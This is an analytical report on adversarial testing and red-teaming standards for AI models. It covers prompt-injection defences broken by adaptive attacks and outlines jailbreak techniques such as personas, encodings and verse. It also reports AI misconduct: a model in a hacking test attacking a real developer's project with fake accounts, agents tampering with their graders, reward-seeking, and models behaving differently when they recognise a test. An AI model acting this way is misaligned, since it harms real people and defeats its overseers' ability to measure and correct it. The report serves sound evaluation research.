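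In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, two AI judges scored the same behaviour, with an average disagreement with people of about 23% for one judge and 28% for the other. Errors on that scale could in principle have hidden the whole difference between the models or doubled it. In most languages both judges were too lenient, so some of the errors would have cancelled out, but in Mandarin both were too strict. Some disagreements arose when an agent started a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. People counted that as a failure, but some judges passed it because the agent hadn't finished.

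Each model attempted only 156 tasks per language, once each. A difference of two percentage points therefore came down to about three tasks.

In the other part, teams from Britain, Australia and the EU measured how well two models could break into practice computer systems. They began from shared settings and changed one thing at a time. The choice between two sets of tasks affected the results far more than anything else they varied. A higher temperature significantly reduced one model's success but not the other's. Published accounts disagree on which model this was, with Seah and colleagues naming E and UK AISI's summary of the same exercise naming F.

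On the easier set of 79 tasks, one model had a mix of successes and failures across its ten attempts on 39 tasks, and the other did on 45. Reporting the average attempt would therefore give a very different picture of the same runs than reporting the best of ten. Doubling the limit on how much text the models could process made almost no difference, but a tenfold increase did in the British institute's later tests. A committee that had set the limit based on the joint exercise would have underestimated more capable models.

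The models also ran into faults in the testing environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. Those tasks could still be solved another way, but the faults may have made the models look less capable than they were. In an adversarial test, a similar fault could make a model look safer than it is.

### What the network's guidance leaves out

The institutes turned some of these lessons into their first best-practice document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026. It covers tests that a program scores, mostly tests of what models can do. It explicitly excludes red teaming, agents and the interpretation of results.

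Much of its advice would nevertheless suit an adversarial test. The guidance recommends that evaluators check an AI judge against human verdicts on a representative sample. It also recommends recording the exact version of the model, whether its safeguards were on, and how repeated attempts were combined into a score. Evaluators are advised to refine their methods on different items from those they use for the final score. As a starting point, the guidance suggests a few items for exploration, 70% to 80% of the rest for refinement and 20% to 30% for scoring. A red team could similarly develop its attacks on one set of goals and report their success on another.

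The guidance says that scoring should always be the same for every model, but that prompts may vary if the aim is to find out the most a model can do, because instructions that suit one model may confuse another. Adversarial tests have a similar reason to vary their attacks, since a determined attacker would adapt to each model. But consistent scoring isn't enough for comparisons between models. As the 46% and 60% example shows, evaluators who use the same judge throughout still have to check its errors on each model separately.

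UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes companion articles by members of the network. In one, Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible about methods but would withhold information that could help attackers, including insights into jailbreaks. This precaution is sensible, but it may prevent outside readers from checking whether two red teams gave their attacks the same number of tries or aimed at equally harmful goals. Another institute could check if it had confidential access to both sets of records.

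## Whether AI models learn to pass the test without becoming safer

The success rate of attacks on a model can fall because the model has become safer, because its developer trained it on similar attacks, or because it recognizes the test. Researchers have tried to separate these explanations by attacking the same defence in several ways, checking whether safety training carries over to new situations, and replaying a real incident in simulation.

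### Defences that failed once attackers adapted

Much of this research concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something a model reads for a user, such as an email or a web page. The attack succeeds if the model carries out the hidden instructions, for example by sending the user's private data to a stranger.

Researchers who propose a defence often test it on a fixed, previously published set of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks to test 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. The team, which included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose the method they thought most likely to work against each defence, such as an automated search or an attacking model that learned from its failures. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 human attackers.

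The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The success rate rose from 2% to 96% against MetaSecAlign, which trains a model on examples of attacks, and from as low as 1% to more than 95% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which only change how the prompt is laid out. The most resistant of four filters failed 71% of the time.

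Nasr and colleagues allowed attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. Attacks could therefore have succeeded 95% of the time even against a defence that made them take ten times as much computing power. The results also depended on the type of attacker. In the scenarios where the team compared the two, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers as a group succeeded every time.

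*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang et al., 2026) reports a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. For each of seven defences on two small open models, it compares the success rates of the most successful fixed attack and the most successful adaptive attack. These rates averaged 21.7% and 41.8% on one model, and the gap was 11.5 percentage points on the other. Some defences that seldom failed against fixed attacks, including MetaSecAlign, failed up to 50% of the time against adaptive ones.

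However, the fixed attacks covered 420 cases and the adaptive attacks only 40, because adaptive attacks take a lot of resources to run. He and colleagues call the 40 cases a "vulnerable subset". If those cases were easier to attack, some of the gap comes from the choice of cases. A 50% success rate on 40 cases is 20 successes, so if adaptive attacks failed on all the other 380 cases, their success rate over the full set would be less than 5%. Comparing both kinds of attack on the same 40 cases would show how much adapting helped.

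### Telling a learned test from a stronger attack

A gap between fixed and adaptive attacks can appear even if no one tailored the defense to the test, because attackers who can revise their attacks usually do better than those who can't. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching involve no training, yet their gaps were about as large as MetaSecAlign's. No model learned from a benchmark in those two cases, though the designers may have adjusted the wording to suit one.

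To tell the two explanations apart, testers need a second fixed set that the developer hasn't seen. It should succeed about as often as the first against models trained on neither. Koretz and colleagues did something similar when they used pupils in other districts to adjust for a test's difficulty. The success rates below are invented.

| Model | Familiar fixed attacks | New fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
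|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 50% | 50% | 95% |
| Defence that learned the test | 2% | 45% | 95% |
| Defence that fails only when attackers adapt | 2% | 4% | 95% |

Both defences have the same gap between familiar and adaptive attacks, and only the new fixed attacks distinguish them. The difference matters to a buyer because the second defence would stop criminals who copy attacks from the internet without changing them.

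Shah, Brinkmann and Angell came closer to a controlled comparison in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026). They trained five models with two methods, BCT and ACT, on identical data, then attacked both versions of each model in the same way. Whether or not the prompt contains an attack, BCT teaches a model to give the same answer, while ACT teaches it to have the same internal activity just before it answers.

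Fixed prompt injections against the model GPT-OSS-20B succeeded 4.4% of the time with the BCT defense and 29.6% with the ACT defense. Under adaptive attack, the rates were 57.4% for BCT and 37.0% for ACT. Stronger attacks could raise both rates, but they don't readily explain why BCT went from the better method to the worse one. BCT's advantage was probably partly specific to the fixed attacks.

The training data did not include the questions in that fixed test, but it did include formats similar to at least two of the test's five attack formats. The model may therefore have learned a type of attack rather than particular questions, as pupils seem to have learned a familiar type of school test.

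The evidence for this is still thin. The fixed and adaptive figures come from different benchmarks, which could account for some of the reversal. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with jailbreaks, the two methods did about equally well on GPT-OSS-20B under adaptive attack. ACT did better against adaptive prompt injection on four of the five models, but neither method gave much protection on one of those four. BCT did better on the fifth but made that model worse at ordinary tasks.

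*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three of Anthropic's models on 7,826 harmful requests. Some attacks used fixed templates. Others reworded each request persuasively and tried it only once, and an adaptive search revised its attempts based on the model's replies. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five AI judges agreed.

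| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| Persuasive rewording, one try | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Part of the difference comes from how Franco counted. Franco counted each request's six template tries separately, but counted the search only once per request, however many times it tried. But even if each of the templates' 80 successes against Opus 4.8 involved a different request, the templates broke only about 1% of requests, and the search broke more than eight times as many.

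The one-try rewordings are more revealing because they did not adapt to the model's replies. They succeeded on about three times as many requests as the six templates together could have on Opus 4.8, and about twice as many on Fable 5. The models' defences may work best against familiar templates, or persuasion may simply be a stronger attack. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing the attacks on models without those defences.

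The newest model, Fable 5.1, did worst on both tests it took. But Franco tested it some months after the others and used a newer attacking model, so the results may reflect a stronger attacker rather than a weaker target.

### Safety training that carries over

A regulator choosing a protocol needs to know how many untested faults each repair also fixes, and this could not be worked out from theory. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) provides some evidence from experiments on older Claude models at Anthropic. Training a model directly on cases like those in a test improved its score on that test but did not improve its results on separate audits. The audits served as the unfamiliar test, so this is much better evidence of narrow improvement than a gap between results on fixed and adaptive attacks.

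Broader training did carry over. When the researchers trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why.

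These results come from one company's models, and they don't establish how well repairs generalize beyond the test in other models. They do show that this depends on how the developer makes the repair. If one developer trained its model on cases like those in the test and another taught its model broader principles, both models could reach the same pass mark, but only the second would be safer elsewhere.

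Variety seems to help with prompt injection too. He and colleagues built their own defence by training a model on attacks from a program that they rewarded for finding different strategies as well as for succeeding. None of six adaptive attack methods then succeeded more than 10% of the time, and they averaged 2.92% on one model and 3.75% on the other. The same team built and attacked the defence, so outside attackers might succeed more often. Still, if developers are going to train on a published attack set anyway, a varied set should do less harm than hundreds of variations on one attack.

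### Leaked problems and graders to please

Developers can also train on a test by accident. SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems from real software projects, was once a standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, as Epoch AI (2026) recounts in *SWE-bench Verified*. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

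SWE-bench Verified measures ability rather than safety, but a list of attacks could enter training data in the same way. In the terms of Lazear's model, this would turn a secret test into an announced one.

Flawed test items can sometimes reveal that a test has leaked. If a problem's test rejects correct solutions, a model that passes has probably seen the expected answer. In an adversarial test, testers could add harmless requests that share the wording of published attacks. A model that refuses these but answers similar requests worded differently may have learned the wording instead of how to recognize the danger.

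Readers can judge such risks better if developers disclose when they built their tests. OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 9 September 2026, six days after publishing it, to clarify which of its alignment tests it had built after training. Alignment tests check whether a model reliably acts as intended, including within the limits people set. OpenAI also cautioned that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

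A model may learn to please whoever scores its behaviour, even without seeing a test. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's behaviour, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Højmark and colleagues studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, 2026). They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The later versions did what the grader wanted more often.

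That could be a serious problem if developers train models against the judge from a standard test. Warnings misled the judge in the institutes' multilingual exercise, and a model trained against such a judge might learn to add warnings while still giving the harmful information. Models that also undergo safety training may behave differently from the o3 versions in this experiment, so it is unknown how large the problem is in products on sale.

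### An attack on a real software project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was testing how well models could break into practice computer systems. It had turned on internet access and turned off the models' safeguards against hacking. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems, according to the institute's *Incident Report*.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In one run, it instead attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people use). It submitted malicious code to a real person's project and created several fake accounts to pressure that person to accept the code. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants. The attack caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

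Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI had set out to measure hacking ability, so a protocol that recorded only whether the model retrieved the data would have missed all nine.

During the attack, Mythos 5 called its targets "personas" and described them as part of the exercise. A Volkswagen ran more cleanly when its software misclassified road driving as a laboratory test, but a model that mistakes real people for part of a simulation may treat them worse.

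### How the institute replayed the attack

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether the model had made an honest mistake. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed misleading words such as "persona". They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

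From that point the model continued its task for up to 50 turns. Another AI program simulated the results of the model's actions, with no connection to the internet. The researchers ran this 25 times for each of nine amounts of added information. In separate runs, they stopped the task and asked the model about the target.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually described an attack as harmful and outside the task. But it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

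Five other models frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm a real person. The result depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, they found a clear mismatch between answers and actions in three models, including Mythos 5. A protocol of direct questions would still have given Mythos 5 a good score for knowing what it should do, but would not have detected what it did during a long and difficult task.

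The model often gave poor reasons for thinking the target was simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. In 12%, it treated the year 2026 as a sign of a simulation, although the date was correct. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers identified favoured continuing the task. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded finishing tasks, but they lacked the details of Anthropic's training needed to check this.

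### From one incident to 100 scenarios

Replaying one incident can't show how common the behaviour is, so the institute also wrote a test with 100 simulated scenarios. Each gives the model a hacking exercise with a permitted target and a summary of failed attempts. The test records how far the model goes towards attacking somebody else. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how the institute ran the test on GPT-6 Astra before its public release. OpenAI published the model's system card on 3 September, so turning the incident into a repeatable test probably took about five weeks or less.

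The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to a forbidden target, as Järviniemi and colleagues report.

| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
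| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

The two zeros have different explanations. Opus 5.5's written reasons for holding back were mostly that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5's were mostly practical obstacles. GPT-5.5's zero may therefore reflect limited ability, and OpenAI's later, more capable models attacked more often. Opus 4.8's 8% may also be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs reached the text limit before the test was over.

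Opus 5 was one of the eight models tested, and the institute also used it to simulate the surroundings and classify the results. Unequal judging errors are therefore a particular concern for anyone using the test to rank models.

### Better behaviour or better guessing

Anthropic's newer models attacked far less than Mythos 5 but also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 mentioned this suspicion in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the test was for, it identified alignment as at least part of the purpose 45% of the time.

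If a model never attacks when it recognizes an alignment test,

measured attack rate = (1 − share of runs in which it recognizes the test) × attack rate in the other runs

Mythos 5 attacked in 60% of runs and recognized the test in 2%, which implies an attack rate of about 61% when it doesn't recognize the test. If Opus 5 had the same tendency to attack, it would have to recognize the test in about 98% of runs to score 1%. Recognizing it in half the runs would lower the score only to about 31%. Recognition would therefore have to be almost universal to explain the whole improvement, though it could easily explain part of it.

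Because a model may suspect a test without saying so, counting written suspicions can't rule out that models recognize almost every test. Anthropic's researchers examined the internal workings of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, and found unwritten suspicion in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural tests, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree on whether better training or awareness of the test explains the newer models' behaviour.

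In April 2026, UK AISI found that Opus 4.7 never actively continued an act of sabotage already under way, while Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time. AISI advised caution in interpreting such results, partly because models were getting better at recognizing tests.

Narrow training could also explain the newer models' scores. Developers have known about this kind of attack since at least August, so they could have trained later models on similar cases. The 100 scenarios all involve hacking exercises, and a model might have learned to respect limits there without learning to respect them when it handles money or medical records. Testing whether the same models take forbidden shortcuts in unrelated work would help show whether the improvement is general or limited to hacking exercises.

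Recognizing a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is, because it may attack more freely than it would in actual use if it thinks nobody real will get hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated that the results of its actions were fabricated in 89% of runs, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. Its 32% attack rate might therefore overstate the danger. But the attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, and models sometimes mistake real work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often this kind of reasoning appeared in the company's internal use. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says its surroundings are simulated.

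More realistic tests would reduce both distortions. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) described a set-up in April whose transcripts the tested models could not reliably tell from real use. By October, the institute had to leave GPT-6 Astra out of its main replay results because the model recognized the simulation too often. The two set-ups differ, so the April one may still work, but testers probably need to recheck a test's realism with each new model.

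## Standard tests and rules for AI models so far

By December 2026, buyers could look up how well dozens of AI models had resisted standard sets of attacks. The European Union required developers of the most capable models to test them adversarially, and the United States had asked developers to submit models for government review before release. None of the published rules sets a pass mark. The clearest pass mark so far comes from a private organization, FAR.AI.

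### FAR.AI's minimum standard

FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards on 29 July 2026, along with a leaderboard of test results. A model meets the standard only if no known or easily discovered jailbreak built from a listed set of techniques reliably gets it to help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons.

Timm and colleagues took most of the 67 building blocks from published research, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three present the harmful request, for example by asking the model to fill the gaps in a chapter of an invented technical book. Others add a persona or a false claim of authority, encode the request, turn it into an image, or follow up on the model's first reply. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways, so FAR.AI tested 1,000 combinations chosen at random and 500 that one experienced red-teamer put together.

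Running all 1,500 attacks on all 360 harmful goals and four models would have taken more than two million conversations, so FAR.AI screened the attacks in stages. It first tried each attack on eight goals in a field such as biology. If the attack succeeded on at least half of them, FAR.AI tried it on 24 new goals, and if it succeeded on half of those, on all 72 goals in the field. An attack that works three-quarters of the time would have only about a 3% chance of failing the first screening.

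| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The costs are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating actual prices. The last two costs are statistical lower bounds, because FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for those models.

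If a model fails to withstand FAR.AI's attacks, this shows that its developer has neglected defences that others already use. But FAR.AI wrote in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that withstanding the attacks is "not a certificate of safety".

The main reason for this caution is that FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which would have cost too much to run at this scale. Its *Model Evaluation* page describes one such attack from its own research, STACK, which gets past layers of filters one at a time. STACK succeeded 71% of the time against defences that conventional attacks had never broken.

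Covert tests by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, also show that passing a test can mean little to the public. In spring 2026, GAO got feasible attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in under 12 hours each, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). Two of the chatbots explained how to build and detonate a bomb intended to cause mass casualties. The other two helped plan attacks on the electrical grid, one with a drone and one with firearms. GAO assigned the chatbots to the two scenarios at random, and its public summary does not identify which chatbot produced which plan.

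GAO's results are consistent with the zeros in FAR.AI's table. GAO needed only one feasible plan from each chatbot, while a universal jailbreak has to work on three-quarters of the goals in a field. GAO also tested earlier versions, and FAR.AI's goals did not include attacking the grid with drones or guns. But a pass does not mean that a chatbot will never help to plan an attack.

### Why the judge matters to the pass mark

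FAR.AI used a small AI model to score each reply in three ways, and counted an attack as successful only if all three scores were high enough. Its staff checked the verdicts on 600 replies by hand and found that the automated judge had wrongly counted 2.3% of the harmless replies as successes and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones.

These errors make the standard more lenient than it looks. If the judge misses 23.6% of harmful replies, an attack that works every time will score about 76%, barely enough to count as universal. In biology, where the judge missed about a third, the same attack would score about 67% and would not count as universal.

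In practice the judge probably makes fewer mistakes on the most successful attacks, since the experts' attacks included ten universal biology jailbreaks for an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, a count of zero is less reassuring in biology than in cyberattacks, where the judge missed only 11%. These differences between fields also mean FAR.AI's counts can't show which field is the most dangerous.

### The Grok update that fixed only biology

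None of those ten biology jailbreaks qualified as universal on Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, the expert attacks produced about as many universal jailbreaks as before, or more. Random search also found more overall on the new version. FAR.AI used the same attacks and judge for both versions, so the improvement in biology was probably real.

The developer probably did not tailor Grok 4.5 to FAR.AI's test, because FAR.AI tested the model in the week of 13 July, about two weeks before it published the standard. Developers have put much of their effort into preventing their models from helping with biological weapons, so this developer may simply have added a safeguard for that field.

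A regulator that tested only biology would have seen the update as a complete success. The theory of incentives left open how many untested faults each repair also fixes. In this case, the repair seems to have fixed few or none in neighbouring fields. One update can't settle the general question, and the developer may also have made the model more compliant in other ways, which would hide any benefit that carried over to those fields.

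### Gray Swan's private attacks

The security start-up Gray Swan launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026 with 17 benchmarks. The tracker's tests of chemical and biological safeguards cover 54 models, compared with seven in FAR.AI's study. Gray Swan publishes the scores but keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data.

Gray Swan gets its attacks from public competitions, for which it has paid more than $1 million in prizes. This is a practical way to turn exploratory testing into a standard test. In a competition in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts against 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Only about a quarter of participants succeeded even once, so a company that hired a handful of testers could get very different results depending on whom it hired.

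The tracker reports the chance that a single attempt will succeed. For chemical weapons, that chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. But attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made fifty would have a 51% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and a 95% chance against Neon. Attempts usually resemble each other, so the real chances are probably lower.

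FAR.AI's count and Gray Swan's percentage can rank the same models differently. A model with hundreds of narrow weaknesses, each exposing one or two answers, would pass FAR.AI's test because it has no universal jailbreak, but it could still do badly on Gray Swan's. A model with a single universal jailbreak that few attackers know about would fail FAR.AI's test but could do well on Gray Swan's.

Gray Swan also measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Since nobody attacks the agents in this test, a good score doesn't imply that a model can resist jailbreaks.

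Private items make outside checking harder, so readers have to trust that Gray Swan chose fair attacks and judged the replies correctly. The company also has a commercial interest in some of the results, because the tracker includes a version of Nemotron that carries the name of Gray Swan's Cygnet line.

### AILuminate's hidden half

AILuminate, which MLCommons launched in December 2024, is an older and broader test. It covers twelve kinds of harm, from violent crime to bad medical advice. MLCommons published half of the test's 24,000 prompts for practice and kept the other half for official tests. To earn the top grade, a system must give unacceptable replies to fewer than 0.1% of the prompts.

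The published half lets developers learn what kinds of faults the test covers without seeing the items that count. Lazear's model suggests that this can lead developers to fix more faults than announcing the exact test would. However, the hidden items can expose a developer that trained on the published ones only if the two halves differ enough. In the American school study, new questions of a familiar design did not reveal that scores were inflated.

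In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak* (2025), Bisconti and colleagues used a language model to turn 1,200 harmful prompts from MLCommons into verse. Across 25 models, the average attack success rate rose from about 8% to about 43%. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to a wider range of styles from the humanities, keeping the intent of each AILuminate task the same.

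The increase doesn't prove that developers had trained on AILuminate, since verse might be a stronger attack. But it does show that a model can refuse a plainly worded request and still grant it when it is written as a poem. MLCommons' separate jailbreak benchmark addresses part of this problem.

### NIST's tests on data that developers never see

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, which began in July 2026, puts more emphasis on secrecy. Organizations with unpublished data submit a dataset and a task, and developers volunteer models. NIST runs the tests in a closed environment and publishes each model's scores with their uncertainty, as NIST (2026) explains in its road map.

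The programme is still tiny. It started with three tests and results from one model, and its plan to grow to hundreds of tests has no dates. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the first tasks involve analysing images related to quantum dots, genomics and events in videos. None involves attacks. NIST warns users not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks.

Its method could still be useful for adversarial testing. FAR.AI sent its attacks through the developers' ordinary online services, so the developers received every prompt. If they stored those prompts and trained on them, private test items would not stay secret for long. A closed environment prevents this. But developers who choose which model to submit could send one prepared specially for the test, whereas FAR.AI tested the models that customers can use. A regulator could test a submitted model on secret attacks in a closed environment,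 then run a smaller set on the public version to check that the two behave alike.

Another part of NIST, its AI centre, contributed to a chemistry test that is closer to red teaming. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes requests whose answers could help either legitimate research or a crime. The test measures whether models recognize the danger, and Sehwag points out that safeguards must not block beneficial work. FAR.AI's and Gray Swan's chemistry scores count only successful attacks, so they don't show whether safeguards block such work.

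### What European law requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to evaluate them with standardized, state-of-the-art protocols, and to carry out and document adversarial testing. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers must also reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

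These duties began to apply in August 2025, although companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

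The Act requires standardized protocols but doesn't contain one. The Commission's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills some of the gap. Developers can choose to sign it and use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to give qualified evaluators enough time and access, to include open-ended testing, and to report their methods and results to the Commission's AI Office. They must also bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available.

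The Code mainly specifies process and reporting, two of the five layers of a standard. It has no common set of attacks, and each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. Two companies could comply fully and still produce attack success rates that aren't comparable.

The AI Office may soon have tests of its own. According to *Model Evaluation*, FAR.AI leads a group that is building evaluations for it on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. These evaluations would let the Commission compare models directly instead of relying on developers' reports. FAR.AI would then be behind both a prominent public leaderboard and a regulator's tests, so an attack its researchers overlooked might be missing from both.

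### A draft standard and a volunteer manual

ISO/IEC 42119-7, the international standard for red teaming AI systems, is still a draft. The project started in April 2025, and on the longest of ISO's usual schedules, 36 months, the standard would appear in spring 2028. It will be voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Its common terms and steps would let a buyer specify a red-teaming exercise in a contract without inventing the procedure, but the buyer would still need to choose the attacks and decide what result to accept.

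Testers can already use the *GenAI Red Teaming Guide*, which OWASP, a software security non-profit, published in January 2025. It covers the model, the product built around it, the supporting computer systems and the product's behaviour in use. This breadth helps because leaderboards test only the model and its safeguards. For example, a bookshop's chatbot might never reveal a book's ending in conversation, while the database of plot summaries behind it is open to anyone. But OWASP doesn't inspect the companies that use its guide, so a claim to have followed it is hard to check.

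### The unpublished American framework

The United States has a voluntary framework that few people outside the government and the large AI companies have read. It stems from an executive order of 2 June 2026. A letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) quotes the order's instruction to create a "classified benchmarking process" for models' cyber capabilities. Officials also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

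The order asks developers to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. An earlier plan allowed 90 days. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* notes that the order expressly bars its use to create mandatory licences.

US officials finalized an AI framework by their deadline of 1 August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the framework tests models' hacking capabilities. Such tests can identify dangerous models, but they don't measure how well a model's safeguards resist attack.

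The administration announced that it had finished a voluntary framework for testing AI models, but did not release the text, the metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The companies at a White House meeting on 4 August, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, accepted the framework. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered or what its thresholds were.

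Protect Democracy, a non-profit, asked for the documents in August and sued on 1 September. On its behalf, Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch is choosing which products companies can release, without oversight from Congress or the public. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

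In its reply of 30 October, the government lists 30 records totalling 60 pages and withholds all of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One record is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 identify the trusted partners who may use a model before its release. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether the government may keep them secret.

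| Rule | Stage in December 2026 | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force, with Commission enforcement since August 2026 | The duty to test and document | The protocol, the attacks and the pass mark |
| EU Code of Practice | In use, voluntary | Process, evaluators' competence and reports to the AI Office | The attacks, the judge and the pass mark |
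| ISO/IEC 42119-7 | Draft | Terms, process and reporting | The attacks and the pass mark |
| OWASP guide | Published, voluntary | Recommended process | The attacks and the pass mark |
| US framework | Finished, voluntary, unpublished | A classified test of hacking ability and a threshold for coverage | Unknown |

### The case for binding protocols soon

If one chatbot refuses to help a criminal, the criminal can try another, so the public's protection depends heavily on the weakest model available. That model's developer may have little reason to improve it, because most of the harm from an attack would fall on people who aren't its customers. FAR.AI therefore wants every leading model to meet a minimum standard. It suggests that governments could make the standard a condition of public purchasing, which would put pressure on developers before any general law existed.

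Opponents can reply that a rule for companies' online services would miss models that anyone can download. FAR.AI tested only models that run on their developers' computers, where the developers can filter requests and replies. Someone who downloads a model can leave out the filters. A strict rule could therefore send skilled criminals to downloadable models and inconvenience everyone else. This weakens the case for a rule but doesn't defeat it, since many would-be attackers lack the skill or equipment to run a large model themselves.

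Supporters also point out that, according to FAR.AI, other developers already have working defences against every weakness it found. But the most robust of these took more than a year of work. A rule with a short deadline could shut out smaller companies and leave the market to the few that already comply. Regulators could give new developers more time, but criminals could use the unprotected models in the meantime.

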